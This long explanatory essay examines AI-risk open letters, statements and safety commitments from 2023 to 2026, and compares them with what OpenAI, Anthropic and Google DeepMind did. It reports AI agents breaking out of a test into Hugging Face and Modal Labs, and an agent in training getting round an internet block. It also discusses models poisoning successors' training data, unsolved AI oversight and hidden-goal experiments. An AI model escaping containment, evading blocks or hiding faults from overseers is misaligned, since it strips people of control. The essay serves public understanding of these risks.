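On three occasions, Altman acted as if a statement's remedy mattered more than its amount of detail. In April 2023 he complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that had none, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that it at least got rid of "that contentious pause business". In October 2025 he did not sign the call for a prohibition, which again asked for a stop.

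Most company leaders are missing from the 2025 list, but a missing name is very weak evidence of what someone thinks about the control problem. People who agree on a danger almost always favor different remedies, so each remedy has fewer supporters than the concern itself. If a hundred experts all fear losing control of AI, but forty want a prohibition, thirty-five want a slowdown and twenty-five want better testing, sixty of them will not sign a letter calling for a prohibition.

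There are other possible explanations for why fewer company leaders signed. Some may have become less worried. Thezvi suspected this, writing that many people had got "much worse" on AI risk since 2023. Some may have distrusted the Future of Life Institute because of its pause letter. Thezvi had declined to sign that letter, and thought that opponents had used it for years as "a club" against anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI. The leaders may also have had more to lose by 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, listed Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as actively pursuing superintelligence. Kokotajlo recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let it be built. A company with that worry was unlikely to sign a demand for "strong public buy-in".

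The employees' signatures on the 2026 list suggest that they had not stopped worrying. The copy of that list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Nine months earlier, fifteen people in total from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the call for a prohibition. Kaplan and Olah, who were on the 2023 list but not the 2025 one, are on the 2026 list.

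Part of the increase surely comes from the frightening incidents of that summer, and part from employees no longer having to contradict their employers to sign. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference is due to the milder request. It does show that many people at these companies were willing to make a mild request for restraint when their employers approved.

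Ball objected that any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign", though this is true of most serious policies. Alexander answered that opponents of slavery could say it was wrong before they had worked out how to end it, and Tegmark made a similar comparison with child labour. Ball accepted that the abolition analogy made some sense, but pointed out that child labour laws are much easier to enforce than the prohibition would be. People can reasonably agree on a goal before working out the policy, but they may lose allies once the law is written.

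Thezvi suggested asking the people who signed the one-sentence 2023 statement to sign it again, to show whether they had changed their minds about the danger or objected to the proposed ban. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it without accepting a ban, and anyone who refused would have to explain what had changed.

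## The 2026 letters from AI company staff and scientists

Amodei signed another joint statement in 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, along with more than a thousand other people who work at AI companies. They published it on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. According to Axios, the agents also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs.

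### What the staff claimed and what they asked for

In a statement of about 150 words, the signers wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They said it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but saw "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

The remark about what the companies believe is a factual claim, and these signers were unusually well placed to know. The remark about control is a forecast. The words "beyond our ability" suggest that people have some ability to control AI now and could lose it if AI advanced too quickly. So a signer could think that present methods work well enough and worry only that nobody will have time to improve them. The Venice signers of 2024 went further, writing that the science of control did not yet exist.

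The staff said their employers could not deal with the problem alone, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself and the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools the world could use to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

They did not list the tools. A technical tool might be a device that lets inspectors check what a data centre is computing without seeing the company's secrets, and a governance tool might be an agreement on who decides when to slow down and by how much.

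A government could do everything the July letter asks without slowing AI development. For example, the United States and China could spend two years building such inspections and then decide that progress was not fast enough to worry them. The 2025 statement, by contrast, asked for an immediate ban and set conditions for lifting it. The July letter sets no condition for starting a slowdown, so its signers put off the hardest argument, which is how dangerous things must get before anyone slows down.

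thezvi, who endorsed the letter, admired this restraint. He praised its drafters for separating preparation from intervention, for writing "pace" instead of "pause", and for leaving out the full scale of the danger, although he would have been more explicit about it himself. These choices surely brought in signatures, but they also made each signature less informative. An engineer who thinks talk of extinction is silly, but who fears a year of uncontrollable cyberattacks, could sign without any discomfort.

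Some journalists missed the distinction that thezvi admired. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

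### Who signed and who answered

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, and thezvi's copy a day later had 1,224. Willison, a software developer and well-known blogger, gave 1,324 a few days later. The table lists the company counts already given for the three largest groups and some of the senior people who signed.

| Company | Signatories | Senior people among them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, co-founders |
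| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 191 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | – | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research |
| Thinking Machines | – | John Schulman, chief scientist |
| Safe Superintelligence | – | Ilya Sutskever |

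Staff of Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. But staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make up about four-fifths of the signatories, even by the highest count. Google's 191 signatories are few for such a large employer.

Several people on the list have authority over training runs and could have promised to slow their own, but they made no promises. Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI before moving to Thinking Machines, came closest to acknowledging this when he commented on the akrolsmir copy of the letter that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. Zhao, who works at Meta, made the most striking comment on the danger. He wrote that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that can exceed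 the best people on "almost every metric of intelligence", which is nearly the 2025 definition of superintelligence. Meta's leaders had stayed off the 2023 list.

The twenty names at the top of that copy include Amodei but not Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis, so those two probably did not sign. Altman's absence can't mean much, because OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Hassabis had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the idea, Gold reported. Press accounts name no Chinese company. Chinese engineers would be unlikely to petition Washington, but an international effort to pace AI would need their employers to take part.

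OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced by thezvi, says that "at some point in the future" progress may be so fast that the world will need to pace it. OpenAI offered to help develop tools for doing so, under the leadership of the US government and with other laboratories and open-source developers. The OpenAI remark quoted in the 2023 pause letter was just as vague about timing. Anthropic was slightly more direct, telling CNN that it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for tools to pace progress, "including the ability to slow it". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not responded when CNN published its story.

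The letter was addressed only to the US government, and the first reports of it mention no reply. In August, policy experts said Congress was unlikely to pass legislation to manage the pace of AI in its current session, but later warnings caught some legislators' attention, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026).

### The Right to Warn letter of 2024

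AI company staff had written a joint letter once before, in June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees signed what became known as the Right to Warn letter. New York Post (2024) reported that eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of them also at Anthropic. The signers listed inequality, misinformation and the loss of control of autonomous systems among the risks of advanced AI. They said loss of control could end in human extinction, but made no claim about whether engineers could prevent it.

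According to The Hill, the signatories wrote that as long as governments did not oversee the companies effectively, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", but that broad confidentiality agreements silenced these employees. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, not to retaliate against people who speak out, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to tolerate open criticism as long as nobody gave away trade secrets.

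Six of the thirteen signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. No company leader signed. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the letter from outside. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems and that it did not release products before the necessary safeguards were in place.

In 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* under his own name. One likely reason is that this letter addressed the government, whereas the 2024 signers had accused their employers and asked them for concessions.

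### The mathematicians' letter to the Royal Society

In early September 2026, several people who had worked inside AI laboratories issued warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by the end of the decade at 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". On 16 September, 42 mathematicians without such inside knowledge added their own warning. All were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and they wrote to its president, Paul Nurse.

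The letter, published as *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, opens with the signers' "extreme concern" about the pace of AI, then states that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) explained why that mattered. He had noticed that people responded to every warning by asking whether they had heard it before, or whether it was only hype from companies protecting their interests. He argued that mathematicians could see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development was worrying.

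Their evidence was AI's work in their own subject. In May an OpenAI model had refuted a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points is placed on a flat surface. Erdős thought this maximum could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Other mathematicians also claimed credit for that result, but they had relied on advanced models too.

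Times Higher Education quotes most of the argument that the signers built on this, which goes as follows:

1. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic now work "at the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject".
2. There is a significant chance that they will become superhuman within a similarly short time.
3. They are very likely about as strong in other technical fields, such as hacking, the control of autonomous weapons and the design of biological and chemical agents, and are improving there just as fast.
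4. People should therefore not dismiss as "hype" the warnings about extinction by former employees of AI companies.

The signers are very well qualified to judge the first step, because a mathematician can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it. The third step is outside their field. Mathematics is unusually easy for AI to practise, since a model can try things and learn at once which attempts succeed. The same is true of code, so the inference to hacking is fairly strong, but it is weaker for biology, where experiments are slow and noisy. Most of the dangers named in the third step are also things people could do with an obedient machine. The mathematicians were persuaded that AI is becoming powerful very quickly, which is a reason to take the control problem seriously, but they did not claim to know whether anybody can solve it.

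In June another group of mathematicians had seemed to give the opposite advice. More than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, as Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reported. They thought developers had a strong commercial incentive to exaggerate and used selected problems as a misleading measure of how well their models reason in general. The complaint about selected problems is close to an objection to the third step above. The two texts don't establish that the profession changed its mind over the summer, because nothing shows that the same people signed both. A company can also exaggerate the abilities of a model that is extremely good.

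Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, hosted Green's post on his blog and said he supported the letter. As a foreign member of the Society he could normally have signed, but his collaborations with AI companies made him ineligible. The rule protected the signers from the accusation of self-interest that critics had made against the 2023 list. It also excluded someone who probably knows more than most of the signers about what these systems can do in mathematics. Michael Harris, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, had criticised Tao's appearance in an OpenAI video, so the organisers had some reason to be strict.

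The signers called the situation an emergency and asked the Royal Society to use its influence to convey that view to the government and the media. They did not ask for a slowdown or a ban. Support grew to almost 200 researchers, but not all were fellows, because Green had invited other mathematicians to add their names. Times Higher Education reported no reply from Nurse, the Society or the government.

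### What the September paper says about control

On 28 September, 22 people published a much longer warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It examines recursive self-improvement, which they mostly call the automation of AI research and development. The first author, Alan Chan, works at the research organisation GovAI; Kyle Chan, who wrote about China's view of AI, is a different person. Alan Chan's co-authors include the Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz.

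An intelligence explosion, as they define it, would compress years of AI progress into months or less, as better AI systems do more of the research that produces still better systems. They estimate that the automated workforce could equal about 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten either way. Leading companies now employ only thousands. To get this estimate, they divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI can generate per day by the roughly 500,000 that an AI system uses on a research task of up to eight hours. They assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

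Such a workforce would not necessarily produce an explosion, because ideas get harder to find. In the paper's model, d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ, where *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). So progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

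The calculation uses earlier estimates from the history of AI research, which put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about seventeen months, so a year's worth of advances at today's pace takes about five weeks. If λ were 0.90 instead, each doubling would take about 8% longer than the last, and the explosion would never start. For two of the three research areas behind the estimates, the margin of error includes values of λ below β.

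Human control is in danger because, as people do less of the research, they lose both the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. Using AI to watch AI might help, but the signatories write that doing so reliably "remains an unsolved challenge" and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system could also "poison" the development of its successors. For example, a model that prepares training data for the next one might leave in examples that teach it to hide the same fault, and nobody would have read them. The signatories cite the agents that broke into Hugging Face as an example of escape from containment. They fear that more capable agents could keep running outside their operators' computers in networks that are hard to shut down, and that at the extreme this could lead to human extinction.

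The plain statement that control is unsolved thus covers only one method, oversight by AI. This method matters because people could not read the output of millions of automated researchers themselves. The letter says that automation would "severely" increase the risk of losing control, but gives no probability.

### What the authors call uncertain

The paper discusses its uncertainties far more openly than any signed statement has. It says that AI research has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, and it considers four obstacles besides the difficulty of finding ideas. Experiments may need ever more computing power as models grow, in which case better software alone could not start an explosion, though the evidence on this is mixed. Data may run short in fields such as biology. Some tasks may be hard to automate, but the paper says it lacks empirical data on this. Training runs,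 which can take three months or more, may set a minimum time for each round of improvement.

They also doubt their own estimates of λ and β, which come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some gains credited to better software may really have come from more computing power, which would make an explosion look likelier than it is. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would understate the chance of one. If an explosion did happen, AI might become superhuman in hacking and mathematics well before it did in everything else, leaving society more time to respond. Automated researchers could also speed up work on safety.

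Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, wrote in Axios that the authors say self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, but later in the article wrote that they consider it far from certain. Only the later description is accurate.

The authors ask governments for better information about how far companies have automated their research, ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and plans for living through one. They go into much more detail than the July signers did. Companies might have to report what share of their research AI does and let auditors work inside the company. Governments might limit how much capabilities can rise in a given period, prepare to pause particular work in data centres, and require some tests to run on computers cut off from outside networks. The authors present most of these as things to "consider", and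 they warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

### Writing a paper and signing a sentence

A signer can only accept or refuse a finished text, while an author can revise it and give reasons and doubts for each claim, so that readers can check the reasoning. A reader who thinks 1.40 is too high for λ can try another value and see how the result changes, as above, but can't test a 22-word sentence in a comparable way.

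Co-authors also have to compromise. In May 2026, Clark (2026) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, that the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 was more than 60%. In the joint paper, he and his co-authors say only that full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously". Each of the twenty-two co-authors would not necessarily defend every line, since they come from different fields. The economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, for example, presumably checked different paragraphs.

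The paper was not open for others to sign, so absence from it means even less than absence from a petition. Yann LeCun did not help write it, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*, which was relaying The Guardian. No author lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind or a Chinese institution, although the authors had the paper translated into Chinese. Song is listed as a Berkeley professor, but in July she had signed as a vice-president of Meta.

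The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft to its recommendations. Neither InfoCom nor Olson mentioned a response from any government.

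## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did after their leaders signed

When Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement, they called on the world to treat the danger as a priority but did not commit to any action themselves. Their companies have since made promises, some of them quite specific, that can be compared with what the companies did.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

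On 5 July 2023, five weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI", a point the statement had left out. The company's main technique was to have people rate a model's answers and train the model towards the ones they preferred. OpenAI expected this to fail once a model was much smarter than its raters, because they would no longer be able to tell good answers from bad ones.

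OpenAI planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it at vast scale to solve the harder problem. To test whether it could trust the first such system, OpenAI would use AI to help people judge other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour and signs of it inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them. It gave itself four years, until July 2027, and would count the problem as solved only if it could convince other researchers that it was. The plan relied on AI supervising AI, which Alan Chan and his co-authors still called an unsolved challenge in September 2026.

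OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on this, compute being processing power. The share was smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the compute the company had secured by July 2023. If a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes such a promise and then buys another 900, it has still promised only 20 units, which is 2% of the total.

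Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team set up to do the work never got close to that share, citing about six unnamed people familiar with the team. They said that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips, and that Mira Murati, who had signed the 2023 statement, was among those involved in the decisions. One said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

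The team of about 25 lasted ten months. Ilya Sutskever, its co-leader and another signer, left OpenAI in May 2024. Jan Leike, the other leader, resigned two days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about future ones.

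Kahn's sources had reason to be resentful, and OpenAI didn't respond to him. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to this one team, and had expected other teams to contribute, so it could argue that their work counted. But it doesn't seem to have published any account of how much computing power it provided, and Leike complained publicly of "struggling for compute". On the available evidence, OpenAI did not keep its promise, which was specific enough for outsiders to check roughly.

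### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. On 20 September an agent in training got round a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. About a week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

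These pauses count in OpenAI's favour because they were costly and no law required them. However, the training pauses followed escapes that the company had failed to prevent, and OpenAI alone decided how long each should last. The shelved release is better evidence of caution because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required safeguards. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) points out that Anthropic might have had to pause while its competitors carried on. In 2024, it joined other companies in making a similar promise at a summit in Seoul.

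Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause independently if adequate safety measures were not in place, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A sensible argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the new condition removes the promise when it would be most useful, because companies are most tempted to skip a safeguard when none of them has a significant lead.

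Amodei increasingly wanted governments to impose the restraint that Anthropic no longer promised to exercise on its own. In June, Axios reported that he had asked for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He warned other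 companies not to dismiss the attack as OpenAI's failure, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in the same way.
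2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. That step could let outsiders confirm a later slowdown, though it doesn't slow anything down itself. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

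He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time could not act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers do have far more to study now, but in 2023 his own staff were already using the models they had for alignment research. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, trying to train a version of Claude with the hidden goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to learn whether standard training would remove the deception. OpenAI wrote that July that it could use "today's models to study many of these problems empirically". Six extra months of such work might not have achieved much, but it would have been of some use.

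Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities differs from Amodei's policy because a company can use a withheld model to build the next one. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Later that month, however, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, so Amodei's third step had some support.

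The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the proposal was far too weak. He compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to a passenger who suggests slowing to 50 instead of stopping.

### What Anthropic has done since

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the six employees may publish their findings without prior approval, with redactions limited to information such as customer data and some details of model design. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praised the commitment but wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the full access they had promised, because the companies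 have intellectual property to hide.

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for a law and described Anthropic's first steps towards following them voluntarily. The table compares the principles with those steps, drawing mainly on the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
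|---|---|
| Risk assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model or to use it internally, as well as at release; publication of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed |
| Tests and audits by the government or approved outsiders; officials could block a model's release, training or internal use | Works with outside evaluators, who have no reported power to block anything |
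| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve the next generation; a regulator could extend it | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
| Safety standards that rise with a model's abilities; officials could stop training or release | Delayed the start of its next model's main training run from November to at least January |

Under the proposed law, officials could stop a company. Under the voluntary version Anthropic decides when to stop and when to resume.

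The 14-day wait applies to research that would make future models more capable, while work on safety and security can use the new model at once. Häggström found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because nothing in the rule seems to stop engineers from using the previous model in the meantime. If each wait were the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress, the total would be about twelve to eighteen months, roughly the "extra year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei has said that Anthropic's own wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei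 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The six-week delay is more substantial. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

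Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, so nobody can confirm that it moved. The company had already told investors in October, in its filing for a stock market listing, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement there could bring legal trouble, and METR's staff may be able to check the dates from inside the company. The delay did not interrupt sales, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

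### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels" in fields such as hacking, biological weapons and AI research. A model that reaches one of these levels could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and the company tests its models for signs that they are approaching one. In September 2025 it extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down.

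Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework never contained a promise as strong as the original one in Anthropic's policy, so the company had less to withdraw. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

Hassabis's view of a slowdown has changed little since he turned down the 2023 pause letter. At Davos in January 2026 he said that a somewhat slower pace than the industry expected might be better for society, but that it would take coordination. Alberto reports that he later backed Amodei's September essay, though only Altman followed his own endorsement with a commitment on evaluators.

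Google's releases do not suggest a slowdown. Freedom Bunker counted four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and quoted Google's Logan Kilpatrick saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Freedom Bunker is a partisan blog, so its count needs some caution, and a company can release models often while pacing its research. But Google doesn't appear to have announced a delay comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

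### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the three companies were also among sixteen that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. The others included Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

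On paper, the Seoul commitment goes well beyond the 2023 statement, and it covers development, which safety rules often leave out. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise an inconvenient one without clearly breaking the commitment. The Seoul text provides for no inspector or penalty. Several companies missed the February 2025 deadline, and none were sanctioned.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, but it published the accompanying safety information only some weeks later. That August Time reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google said it was honouring. The parliamentarians could embarrass the company, but they had no court or regulator to take the complaint to.

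### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four parts almost in full. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team would check that these controls worked, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check them again, and a board committee would receive the reports and see that problems were fixed.

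The hacking clause seems to be a response to the summer's incidents, and it is a promise about controlling AI. Nobody knows how to guarantee that control, so a company could break the promise despite its best efforts.

The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that its signers did not promise to pause, or to withhold a model that failed an audit. It is stronger on outside checks, because every signer accepted an independent auditor. However, the government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could presumably choose a lenient auditor.

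The AI Responsibility Accord is also unenforceable. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing". The signers conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Until that happens, the companies' most enforceable statements about safety may be those in their share filings, because misleading investors is illegal.

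### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature in 2023, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing. Its signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They said the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

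At least 80 people had signed when The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) covered the petition's launch. The signers have opposing views on AI. Nate Soares, Max Tegmark and Holly Elmore want development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, is a leading voice in the movement to speed it up. Émile Torres had attacked the 2023 statement as the product of an ideology that several other signers share. Verdon could sign because he dislikes regulation and Soares because he fears extinction, so their signatures show agreement about Anthropic and little else. The signers attribute the warning about losing control to Anthropic and do not assert the danger themselves.

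Some signers had an interest in the matter through xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety had listed Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, as an adviser to it in 2025. But anyone can check the main charges without trusting the signers.

The charge about pledges is true in substance. Hendrycks argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments, Exame reported. The word "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published the new policy and the press covered it. The charge of racing is also well supported. Mint reported that Anthropic's share filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which could give the company a competitive advantage. Tegmark claimed that the company boasts of this to investors "in private", but a share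 filing is a public document.

The lobbying charge is the hardest to judge. The Center alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight. In his November essay, Amodei asked for federal rules that would leave states free to go further in most areas and would not shield companies from liability. A company that only wanted weak rules would not ask for this, but his position on a future law doesn't show what Anthropic's lobbyists did about the state bills.

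### Warning and racing

The companies' best answer is that a careful company at the frontier improves what the others do. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic has also long argued that safety researchers need to study the most capable models.

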